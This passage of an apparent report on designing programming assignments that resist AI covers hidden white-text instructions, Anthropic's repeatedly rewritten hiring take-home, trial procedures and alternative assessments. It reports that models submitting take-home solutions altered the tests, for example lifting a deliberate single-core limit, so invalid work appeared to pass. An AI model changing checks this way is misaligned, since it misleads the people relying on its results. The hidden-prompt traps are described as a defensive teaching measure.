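Students can also come across hidden text. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind and partially sighted students, normally read the underlying text. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln warns that these students will hear a white-text instruction as part of the assignment. Students who copy the assignment into another program to work on it may see the instruction too, because pasting can remove the white formatting.

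Suppose the hidden line is an instruction to name a variable `marigold`. A blind student who hears it has no reason to doubt it, so they use the name, which the teacher then takes as a sign of cheating. If the hidden text changes the question instead, the student solves the wrong problem and loses marks.

Shekhar and colleagues say that their files are designed not to interfere with screen readers, and recommend that disability services check them before use. But their method works because the extracted text is wrong, and screen readers generally depend on extracted text. The 12 graduate students who rated the files judged how readable and normal they looked, which doesn't show whether they work with screen readers. A teacher could give a clean copy to anyone who needs one, but if one student shared it, the whole class could get around the trick.

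## How long does resistance last, and how can an instructor test for it?

Most studies of resistant assignments try each design once, on models from a single year, so they can't show how long a good result lasts. The best-documented history of repeated testing comes from hiring. Since early 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has given applicants for one kind of engineering job a take-home programming test. The test's designer, Hume, tried successive Claude models on it and rewrote it when they did too well. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Hume published in January 2026, describes what happened each time.

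### A simulated chip

The applicants want to be performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that train and run language models. Hume wrote a Python program that simulates such a chip. Applicants receive a correct but slow program for the simulated chip and have to make that program finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The score is the number of cycles, so it can still rank applicants when all their programs are correct.

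The chip is fast only when it does many things at once. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) lists what the chip can do in one cycle: up to 12 calculations on single numbers, 6 on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores to memory and one instruction that controls the order of execution. The starting code in the version that Anthropic later made public does one thing at a time and, according to trirpi's *anthropic performance takehome*, takes 147,734 cycles.

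The program moves 256 items down a branching tree for 16 rounds. In each round it looks up a number at each item's current position and uses that number to calculate which branch the item takes next. That makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 lookups, which at two lookups per cycle take at least 2,048 cycles, however well the programmer arranges everything else.

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains how to get below this apparent limit. The top three levels of the tree have one, two and four positions. A program can load the numbers stored there once, then select the right one by calculation without loading again. Lower levels hold too many numbers for this to save time, but it works for more than 280 of the 512 groups of eight lookups. With 280 groups handled this way, the other 232 need 1,856 loads, or 928 cycles.

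### Three versions and a discarded attempt

Hume originally gave applicants four hours and let them use AI tools, expecting that a model could not finish such a long task alone. He was right for a little over a year. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried Claude Opus 4 before its release, and it beat almost everything people had produced in four hours.

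For version two, Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, then wrote new starting code that began at that point. Applicants now started at 18,532 cycles, according to the instructions to the public copy (Anthropic, 2026). Hume also added features to the chip and removed the option of dividing the work among several processor cores, which Claude could already do. The time limit fell to two hours because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks.

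Version two lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5, also tested before its release, reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped at what looked like a fixed limit on memory loads, as most people do. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours, its score matched the best any person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

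Colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce and wanted to let people use the tools they would have on the job. Another suggestion was to require a much better score than Claude Code reached alone. But people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and Claude Code works quickly, so they would always be trying to understand changes it had already made. Hume feared that their best strategy would be to watch it work.

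Hume next based a problem on a difficult task from real work, swapping the rows and columns of a block of data without making several reads wait for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole calculation around the data. After Hume changed the problem to rule this out, Opus 4.5 failed to find the best solution until he let it reason for longer. Hume thinks the model had plenty of training data to draw on, because engineers have struggled with the same problem on many kinds of chip.

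The replacement that worked was a much stranger test, modeled on puzzles by the games company Zachtronics in which players write tiny programs under severe restrictions. In its game *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds only about ten instructions. Hume's puzzles use a very small instruction set, and solutions with fewer instructions score better. Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume tried. Hume then wrote more and had colleagues check that people less familiar with the puzzles could still beat the model. Applicants get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether to build some, with or without AI.

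Early scores on the puzzles agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work, but the puzzles do not resemble the job as the original test did. Hume regretted this and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

### Later models and the replacement

Nobody seems to have published results for later Claude models on Hume's puzzles. Agents overcame the esoteric languages in *EsoLang-Bench* within months by writing programs that generated the code, which is a discouraging precedent. But code generated this way tends to be long, so a score that rewards short programs may hold up better.

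The closest evidence is Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), in which 16 models tried 55 puzzles from or based on *TIS-100*, another Zachtronics game. The game gives the player twelve processors that each hold 15 lines of code, and even multiplying two numbers takes some planning. The models had the manual and between 10 and 45 minutes per puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55 in their only scored attempt at each, and the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 45.

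The models did less well at making their solutions efficient. On a scale where 100 means matching the records that players have set over a decade, Opus 5.5 scored 77.2 and GPT-6 Astra 78.0. Together, the 16 models also set three new speed records. *TIS-100* solutions have long been public and may be in the training data, so these results may overstate how well the models would do on Hume's puzzles, which are private. But applicants have hours rather than a decade, so a model could beat most applicants without matching the records. The replacement may well no longer separate good applicants from the newest models.

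Rieseberg, a hiring manager on another Anthropic team, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026 because the results no longer provided useful information about candidates (*Hunger beats tenure*, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. Neither source discusses the performance engineers' test.

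### Scores without a time limit

Anthropic released the original test in January 2026 and invited people to beat Opus 4.5 in their own time. The table adds later results to Anthropic's figures. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the community leaderboard described in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*.

| | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
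| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | Not stated | 1,790 |
| Best person within the time limit | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | Many hours | 1,363 |
| A person's published solution, February 2026 | No limit | 1,218 |
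| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Opus 4.5's scores alone range from 1,790 cycles to 1,363, depending on how long it ran and in which harness. Opus 4's best score is just above the 2,048 cycles that the lookups take if they all go to memory. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Gemini 3 Pro got stuck near the same score, reaching 2,160 cycles in about 30 minutes for $3 and barely improving in two more hours. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro may both have missed the trick of replacing lookups with calculation.

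People with unlimited time were still ahead in January 2026. Anthropic described the best human solution as substantially better than 1,363 cycles but did not publish its cycle count, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has overtaken it. Paradigm warns that the leaderboard's model scores come from single runs and may not be reproducible. Fable 5 may also have benefited from solutions people posted since January. A course assignment faces the same risk as soon as one student posts an answer online.

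### How a hiring test differs from coursework

Hume's test ranks experts, so it remains useful when a model beats most applicants, as long as the best applicants outscore the model. A course, by contrast, needs a task that most of the class can finish and a model cannot. By that standard, version two of his test failed when Opus 4.5 reached the passing score, even though the model had not yet matched the best person.

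The difference also limits which of Hume's remedies a teacher can use. Moving the starting point to where the model begins to struggle makes the test harder for everyone. That is acceptable when the aim is to find a few excellent engineers, but in CS1 it could make the first step too hard for most students.

Applicants were allowed to use AI, so Hume's test did not have to reveal who had used it. A teacher who forbids models at home needs the task itself to make pasting useless. Hume could also try new Claude models before anyone outside Anthropic had them, while a teacher may set an assignment before a stronger model comes out and collect it afterward.

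### Testing an assignment before setting it

Two of Hume's trials would have been misleading if they had ended early. Opus 4.5 seemed stuck on version two until it received a target, and unable to solve the data problem until it had more time to reason. The following procedure is meant to avoid mistaking a temporary failure for resistance, and to match what a student could do without understanding the task.

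1. Choose the strongest model that students can get and run it in a coding agent. Test a free chatbot separately if many of them are likely to use one.
2. Put every file that students will see into a folder, including starter code, sample tests, slides and relevant earlier assignments. Leave out the solution and the hidden tests.
3. Select the highest reasoning effort and a generous time limit.
4. Ask for a finished submission in a plain sentence or two.
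5. Return any error message or autograder feedback that a student would receive. If the agent stops early, tell it that full marks are possible. Decide beforehand how many such messages to allow, and give no hints that require knowledge of the subject.
6. Mark the submission with a clean copy of the tests.
7. Repeat from the beginning in a new folder and a new conversation, with any memory of earlier attempts switched off.
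8. Read the failed submissions to see whether a student could have repaired them easily.
9. Record the number of attempts and passes, the date, the model, its settings, the agent software and the machine. Repeat the test every term.

The clean copy matters because agents sometimes change the tests, and a teacher who trusted the agent's own test results would then pass an invalid solution. On the day Anthropic released its take-home, it received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, but none was valid because in each case a model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic explains that this can happen even when the user doesn't intend to cheat. For example, a model writes a program for several cores, which the simulator supports, but the program runs no faster. The model then "fixes" the setting that limits the chip to one core, although Hume had chosen that limit deliberately.

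The record should include the machine used for the test because its resources can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the setup alone could shift agents' scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. A program that fails on the instructor's computer because it runs out of memory or lacks a package might pass on a student's better setup.

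The teacher should also run the same procedure on the ordinary version of the assignment, for comparison. A teaching assistant or former student can then try the new version without a model to check that people can finish it in the time allowed. Hume used colleagues for this.

### How many attempts to run

Suppose a model passes an assignment in 30% of separate attempts, so the assignment's resistance R is 0.7. A student who can submit five independent answers and see the results fails only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.7^5 = 0.17, so the student has an 83% chance of passing. Pasting the errors back into the model probably raises that chance.

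A few failed trials therefore say little about how safe an assignment is. If a model's true pass rate is p, the chance that it fails N times in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest pass rate that N failures still leave plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
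| 50 | 6% |

A model that fails an assignment five times out of five could still have a pass rate as high as 45%, and at that rate a student with five tries would get at least one pass 95% of the time. Five failures are therefore too few to conclude that the assignment works. Twenty attempts are a more sensible minimum for an assignment that appears to resist.

An instructor needs fewer attempts to reject a design. If the model passes three out of three, the instructor can conclude with the same confidence that it passes more than a third of the time, which is too often for most purposes.

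The same calculation works for a long run of passes. ChatGPT passed each of Kaltchenko and Tiwana's quantum assignments in 50 sessions out of 50. If an assignment's resistance were R, the chance of 50 passes would be (1 − R)^50, which drops to 5% when R is 0.058. Each assignment's resistance is therefore below about 6%, with 95% confidence. This result applies only to the tasks, model and manner of use in those trials, so an instructor would need to run new trials for a new model.

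### Are tasks that are hard for models also hard for students?

Making an assignment harder until a model fails is of little use if the students fail first. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 120 students on the same eight problems in a final programming exam at Peking University. An automatic judge checked every submission, and the models could revise a rejected program a limited number of times.

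| Level intended by the teacher | Models that passed | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 of 10 | 95.8% |
| Basic | 10 of 10 | 88.3% |
| Medium | 10 of 10 | 83.3% |
| Medium | 10 of 10 | 79.2% |
| Harder | 10 of 10 | 25.0% |
| Medium-hard | 9 of 10 | 5.0% |
| Hard | 9 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Extremely hard | 1 of 10 | 0% |

The rank correlation between the models' pass rates and the students' was 0.866, where 1 would mean that the problems had the same order of difficulty for both. But the models' pass rates stayed high on harder problems that most students failed. Nine of the ten models solved a problem that only two students solved. Every student failed the only problem that more than one model failed, so no selection from the eight problems would have made most models fail while letting most students pass.

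Yan and colleagues were studying how to compare the difficulty of exams, and nobody had designed these problems to resist models. Students working at home would also have had more time. So the exam does not rule out tasks that are easier for people than for models. The turtle drawings for schoolchildren were such a task for the models of 2025, as were Hume's puzzles for Opus 4.5. But those tasks relied on particular weaknesses in reading pictures and handling unfamiliar instructions, and making an exercise harder overall does not have the same effect.

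A model may still help a teacher notice when a redesign has become too hard. In another part of the study, a model read problems along with their solutions and rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. For 79 problems from exams in data structures and algorithms, higher ratings went with lower student pass rates (a correlation of −0.871). For 106 problems from an introductory course, the correlation was weaker, at −0.552. The ratings were also somewhat unstable, differing by a level in five of 13 groups of identical problems. In an introductory course, then, a trial with a few students would be a better guide.

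### How long teachers expect resistance to last

Some teachers think assignments can no longer resist language models. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote in *How do you design AI-resistant assignments?* (December 2025) that designing resistant take-home work for undergraduates or first-year graduate students "feels impossible", though it might have been possible with the models of the GPT-3.5 era. Akbar and colleagues describe two views from the July 2026 workshop, that resistance is no longer possible and that it might last a semester. These are all opinions, and neither source tested any assignments.

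Hume's experience partly supports the estimate of a semester. The original test lasted a little over a year, its successor lasted several months, and the data problem failed in trials. But these were tests for experts, and how long they lasted depended on when Anthropic finished new models. An assignment can also lose its resistance without a new model, as the esoteric languages did when GPT-5.4 received tools.

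Workshop participants who discussed the question went on to consider tasks that remain worthwhile when a model does part of them. One suggested asking whether students benefit from a task, a test that does not depend on what models can do next year. Akbar and colleagues estimate that published research lags the tools by 12 to 18 months. If resistance lasts only a semester, a design will usually stop working before other teachers can read the study recommending it.

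## What can instructors assess besides the submitted code?

If a resistant design lasts only about a semester, instructors can't rely on a working program alone to show what a student can do. Working programs were weak evidence even before ChatGPT. *Explain Your Code* cites a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their own code.

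Many of the alternatives came up at the July 2026 SIGCSE workshop on computing assessment, which 73 people joined. The report by Akbar and colleagues is good evidence of what teachers are trying and where they run into trouble, but not of which methods work, because it describes a discussion among people who chose to attend and includes no measurements.

### A supervised change to the student's own program

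A teacher can let students write a program at home and then have them change it in a supervised room. Suppose they have handed in the word-counting program that uses only lists and loops, in which ties go to the word that appears first. The new task is to give ties to the word that comes first in the alphabet. A student who understands the program finds the comparison that picks the largest count and extends it:

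```
if counts[i] > counts[best] or (
        counts[i] == counts[best] and words[i] < words[best]):
    best = i
```

Asking a student to change the submitted code tests whether they can find the right place in it and predict the effect of a change. It doesn't show that the student wrote the original or could write a similar program from scratch. The student can still prepare by asking a model to explain the code and suggest likely changes. Much of that preparation is learning, so the instructor may not mind.

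This kind of check mainly takes supervised time, since an autograder can mark the result. A class of 400 in labs of 40 needs ten sessions, and students in later sessions will hear about the task from students in earlier ones, so the teacher needs several changes of similar difficulty. The same change can also be harder to make in one student's program than in another's. Kaltchenko and Tiwana recommend this kind of check, and workshop participants recommended adding it to oral exams because students can rehearse an explanation. Neither source reports results from a class.

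### Oral examinations

In an oral exam on code, an examiner asks why the student chose a method, what a line does or how the program would handle a new requirement. One workshop participant said that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their submission.

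A student can also study a model's program closely enough to explain it. One teacher described a student who had clearly used AI to write the code but answered every question about it. The teacher felt that the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. Other participants replied that if the course allowed AI, the student had used it well, and if it didn't, the offence was breaking that rule, not the performance in the exam. A poor performance is also hard to interpret, because it can come from nerves or trouble with the language.

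*A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses* (Ohmann and Novak, 2025) describes oral final exams in five software engineering classes at two small institutions. Students were surveyed before and after, and they considered the exams a good assessment of their knowledge. Ohmann and Novak conclude that the format is effective and practical for classes of about 20. The evidence consists of students' opinions and the instructors' own judgement, so it is more useful for judging whether people accept oral exams than how accurate the grades are.

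*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) compared exam scores across three years. In autumn 2025, a first programming course of 96 students at Utah State University lifted its ban on AI. After each weekly assignment, students had 48 hours to attend a 15-minute interview about their code with a teaching assistant or the instructor. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's mark, and students who missed it got zero for the assignment.

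Students took the same two supervised exams as in 2023 and 2024, and their average scores did not differ significantly from either year. The paper calls a rise of about 2% an improvement, but it could be chance. The course also moved lectures to video and used class time for exercises, so the interviews may not explain the steady scores. The exams had multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, which test reading code more than writing it. Still, the results are some evidence that a first course can allow AI without lowering exam scores if students must explain their work every week.

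*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) identifies two recurring limits in research on oral exams in computing: examiners' hours grow with enrolment, and consistent grading depends on a script. The University of Sydney's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* argues that the time is comparable to marking reports, since a 3,000-word report takes at least 15 minutes to mark. But automatic marking of programs takes almost no staff time, so for a programming course most of these hours are extra. The table compares Utah State and Sydney with a large introductory course cited in *Explain Your Code*:

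| Course | Students | Format | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah State | 96 | 15 minutes a week | 24 hours of interviews a week |
| Sydney | More than 400 | One 10-minute conversation | At least 67 hours of conversation |
| Large introductory course | 628 | Two 5-minute exams | About 180 hours in total |

Utah State's weekly interviews would take 100 hours a week for 400 students. Some workshop participants reduce the load by examining only a few students each week, without announcing whose turn it is. Another participant ran code reviews for 200 students by training 10 to 15 teaching assistants, who sat in together on the first round to agree on standards.

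### AI as the examiner

A model can also conduct the exam. *Explain Your Code* describes 546 such exams, taken by 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. They then sat alone in a recorded room, at a computer that blocked other software, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about particular lines of their code. The course used one model to question students, another to grade the transcript, and a third to review the code. The exam made up 75% of the grade and the code review 25%.

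The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average, or about $750 in total. On the two exercises with automated tests, the median test score was 100, so the tests hardly distinguished between students. On the last exercise, exam scores correlated with students' grade averages (0.42) but hardly at all with the quality of their code (−0.07). This is consistent with the exam measuring something the code did not. But good students may also be better at typing a clear answer under time pressure, and nobody compared the exam grades with those of human examiners.

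The system also made errors. Students filed 23 appeals, and staff upheld 16 at least in part, including all five that disputed the exam itself. In 148 of the 216 code reviews for the last exercise, the model deducted points for a fault in a file that the staff had supplied. *Explain Your Code* also reports that the panel of models grading in a similar system at New York University agreed poorly until the models had consulted one another. That system, described in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), passes cases of strong disagreement to a person.

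### Proctored tests

A proctored test shows what a student can do without a model, if phones and other devices stay out of reach. It scales better than an oral exam, but an hour-long test can't show whether someone can design and maintain a larger program. Workshop participants also found paper exams slow to mark, and one participant has students bring laptops so that software can do part of the marking. Remote supervision is harder, and several participants said that software for flagging suspicious behaviour had increased the number of recordings staff had to review.

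Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, describe how Virginia Tech combined supervised tests with permission to use models. Its CS2 course, which had 442 students in autumn 2025, cut programming assignments from 45% to 25% of the grade and raised supervised tests from 35% to 55%. Students had to state in each file what help they had used. The multiple-choice tests often used code closely related to the assignments, so students who had worked through the assignments would be better prepared. Each test had a supervised retake a week later.

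Visits to office hours rose from 1,151 the previous semester to 1,350, although the class was smaller. This may be partly because students had to come in to see which test questions they had got wrong. Students' rating of how much the instructor cared about them rose from 4.7 out of 6 the previous autumn to 5.3. Ellis and colleagues had no control group, and they measured how students sought help and felt about the course, not how much they learned. The retakes took up class days and required question banks, and staff had to check every variation of the questions.

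Supervised tests can also reveal problems that homework marks don't, as the gap between homework and exam marks in Ding's Python course suggests. One workshop participant, who gives four 50-minute exams in a testing centre, saw scores in one course drop by five points from one semester to the next and suspected that students were now doing the assignments with AI.

### Version history and interaction logs

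Instructors can check a project's history in version control, software that stores successive versions of a project with the time of each change. If a program grows from 20 lines to 400 in one step, the student may have pasted the new code. Some workshop participants set many small milestones to make such jumps easier to see. Others collect the student's conversations with the model, or a written reflection on how the work went.

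Edit logs are easy to misread. A Utah State course required students to use software that logged every edit. Pastes accounted for 61.0% of the characters in students' assignments in autumn 2024, when the course banned AI, and 68.1% once it allowed AI. But Fowles and colleagues counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, so a student who moved their own code would also raise the figure. Students also spent about as much time and typed about as much after the change as before, so more pasting didn't clearly mean less effort.

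A coding agent can produce a convincing history by saving its work in small steps, and a chatbot can write the reflection. One workshop participant proposed a video reflection because it would be harder to generate, but a facilitator had already seen students use AI to write their video scripts. Some students also declare that they used no AI just to avoid describing how they used it.

The participants who discussed fairness all said they do not grade this evidence. They use it to make students think about how they work and to improve the course. Collecting logs from several hundred students is easy, but someone has to read them, so a teacher might read only the logs of students whose exam results don't match their homework.

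### Critique of generated code

Students can look for faults in a model-written program instead of writing one themselves. *LLM Programming Exercises* lists many variations. In one, students get a deliberately faulty program and look for the smallest repair for each bug. In another, a model writes tests for a student's function, and the student identifies the redundant tests and the missing cases. Both exercises show whether students can judge code, which is useful when so much of it comes from models.

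Students who are asked to critique a model's code at home can have a model write the critique. When one workshop participant required transcripts of students' evaluations, students had AI generate those too. Current models also solve introductory exercises so well that there is little to criticise. Teachers can prompt a model to write bad code, but only supervision ensures that students find the faults themselves. Marking written critiques from 400 students also takes much longer than marking programs with automated tests.

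Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, ran a randomised experiment with 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six homework assignments ended with a hard exercise. Half the class solved it, and the other half gave it to ChatGPT-4o and graded the answer. The groups swapped roles after the third assignment. The researchers chose exercises that ChatGPT-4o consistently got wrong. In one, the task was to build the longest possible roller coaster from a set of parts. ChatGPT typically forgot to sort the parts first, and the graders had to find such errors and explain why they mattered.

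Two exam questions required the same ideas as earlier homework exercises. The average scores were:

| | Graded ChatGPT's answer | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hard exercises, homework 1–3 (of 10) | 5.97 | 5.85 |
| Hard exercises, homework 4–6 (of 10) | 6.72 | 4.15 |
| Related midterm question (of 15) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Related final exam question (of 15) | 5.43 | 5.79 |

There was no significant difference on either exam question or on the exams as a whole. The midterm question is weak evidence, because more than half the students scored zero on it. Homework scores were higher for grading, but this is not clear evidence of learning because teaching assistants marked the two kinds of answer by different criteria.

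The experiment changed only one exercise in four, worth 10 of the 100 points on each assignment, and students solved the other three as usual. So the result supports replacing a small part of the homework with critique, but not designing a course in which students mostly judge code and rarely write it. Current models could probably find many of ChatGPT-4o's mistakes, so a student could now have a newer model do the grading.

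### Projects larger than a student could finish alone

Some teachers set projects that they expect students to complete with AI. In one machine learning course from the workshop, students add a feature to an existing open-source program whose code and languages they may never have seen. Such a project can show whether a student can divide up the work, direct a model and check the result. But if the teacher grades only the finished program, a student who delegated all three tasks can get the same mark.

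In the systems programming course with 700 students, the projects went well but failure rates on the in-person tests rose. The course also shows how hard such projects are to grade. The teacher set some technical requirements, such as several processes that communicate with each other, and let students choose what to build. Staff graded a written explanation and a video of up to five minutes, and a script checked that the code compiled.

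When the teacher later inspected the code, it was poor and clearly did not meet the specification. She saw this immediately but doubted that her teaching assistants could do so without a lot of training. The projects went well partly because nobody examined the code during grading. Many students had used AI to write their video scripts, but they had thought about the scripts enough for their explanations to make sense. The grading took an enormous amount of her time, much of it spent coaching the assistants.

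Open projects can also be unfair because a student who pays for a stronger model may produce a better program. A university can provide access for everyone, but some students refuse to use AI for environmental, ethical or privacy reasons. Teachers at the workshop suggested small models that run on a student's own computer, though these are often less capable.

### AI-free first courses or assignments built around AI

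Workshop participants disagreed about whether beginners should work without AI. Those in favour argued that students have to understand code before they can check what a model writes, and that AI helps students most when they already know the material. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Explain Your Code*, gives this view some support. Developers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average.

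People who wanted to build courses around AI replied that students use it regardless of the rules, and that professional programmers now direct models and review their work. Some proposed teaching code reading early because they expected the skill to remain useful. But one teacher who had designed a course on reading code no longer believed in it six months later, after a week of having one model write code and another review it, with no person reading any of it.

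The two sides agree more about assessment than about homework, since many who allow AI at home still test students without it. They differ mainly on whether students can learn the basics while a model does part of their early work. Utah State's exam results suggest that students can if someone questions them every week, but the course changed too many things at once for the results to be conclusive. The systems course, which had no comparison group, suggests that a good project alone is not enough.

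### Marks for improving on a model's work

*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes the most detailed version of an assignment built around AI. Before the assignment starts, the instructor has AI systems solve it repeatedly, with feedback, and publishes their best results. Students can use any AI they like but get extra marks only for improving on those results. The assignment is meant for advanced courses, and Shrivastava accepts that introductory courses may still need short tests without AI.

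The task needs several measures of quality that trade off against each other. Shrivastava's example is a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but sometimes wrongly reports one that isn't. Using less memory generally means more false reports, and programs also differ in speed. The published baseline, called the Pareto frontier, consists of the AI-written programs that no other AI-written program matches or beats on every measure.

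An invented example with two measures, compactness and speed, shows how the marking works. Suppose the AI programs on the frontier score (8, 3) and (4, 7). Each score marks out a rectangle from the origin, and together the two rectangles cover an area of 40. A student's program scores (6, 6). Adding its rectangle raises the total to 46, so its surplus is 6. A program that scored (4, 6) would add nothing, because one of the AI programs is just as compact and faster. In general:

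surplus = V(F ∪ {s}) − V(F)

F is the frontier, s is the student's score, and V is the area covered, or the volume when there are more than two measures. Only surplus above a threshold earns extra marks. The threshold allows for measurement error and for what a student might gain just by paying for more AI attempts, which the instructor estimates by running such attempts beforehand. Every student gets the same limited number of test runs on a server with hidden test data.

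With this method, instructors don't need to guess who wrote the code, but Shrivastava acknowledges that a surplus certifies only the program and doesn't show that the student understands it. Shrivastava therefore suggests supporting evidence such as design reports and oral checks. The guarantee also covers only the AI systems that the instructor tried. If a stronger model comes out during the semester, a student may beat the baseline by pasting the assignment into it.

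The baseline may also be too strong, as Hume feared with a similar rule for Anthropic's hiring test. Students have more time than those applicants, but if few of them can beat the best AI program, the extra marks will not distinguish between the rest of the class. If no student beats it, Shrivastava would take that as a sign that the task or its measures need to change. The June paper has no results from students because the first trial was planned for autumn 2026, in a course at Rice University.

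### Take-home tasks as practice

Several workshop participants thought that most of a grade should come from work teachers can verify, with take-home assignments as practice for it. A resistant task can still be useful as practice. An unusual requirement stops some careless pasting and gives students a specification they have to read closely. The teacher can then ask students to change their code under supervision or answer a test question based on that requirement, which puts those who skipped the work at home at a disadvantage.

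*Evaluating Programming Skills in the Age of LLMs* (Coriell, Kiremire and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at Louisiana Tech University that cut take-home programming from 20% of the grade to 5% and moved the other 15% to three handwritten quizzes on the same material. Each quiz takes less than ten minutes and shares a class period with an existing exam. An autograder marks the homework, which leaves the instructor time to mark the quizzes.

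A student who pastes every assignment can therefore gain at most 5% of the course grade from it, compared with 25% at Virginia Tech. The smaller share also limits the harm when an assignment design stops working halfway through a semester. But it gives students less reason to do the homework, unless they believe it will help them in the quizzes. Coriell and colleagues surveyed only 26 honours students in one term, of whom 92% thought the homework matched what the class had taught, but only 69% considered the paper quiz appropriate. The survey did not test whether the students learned more than before.
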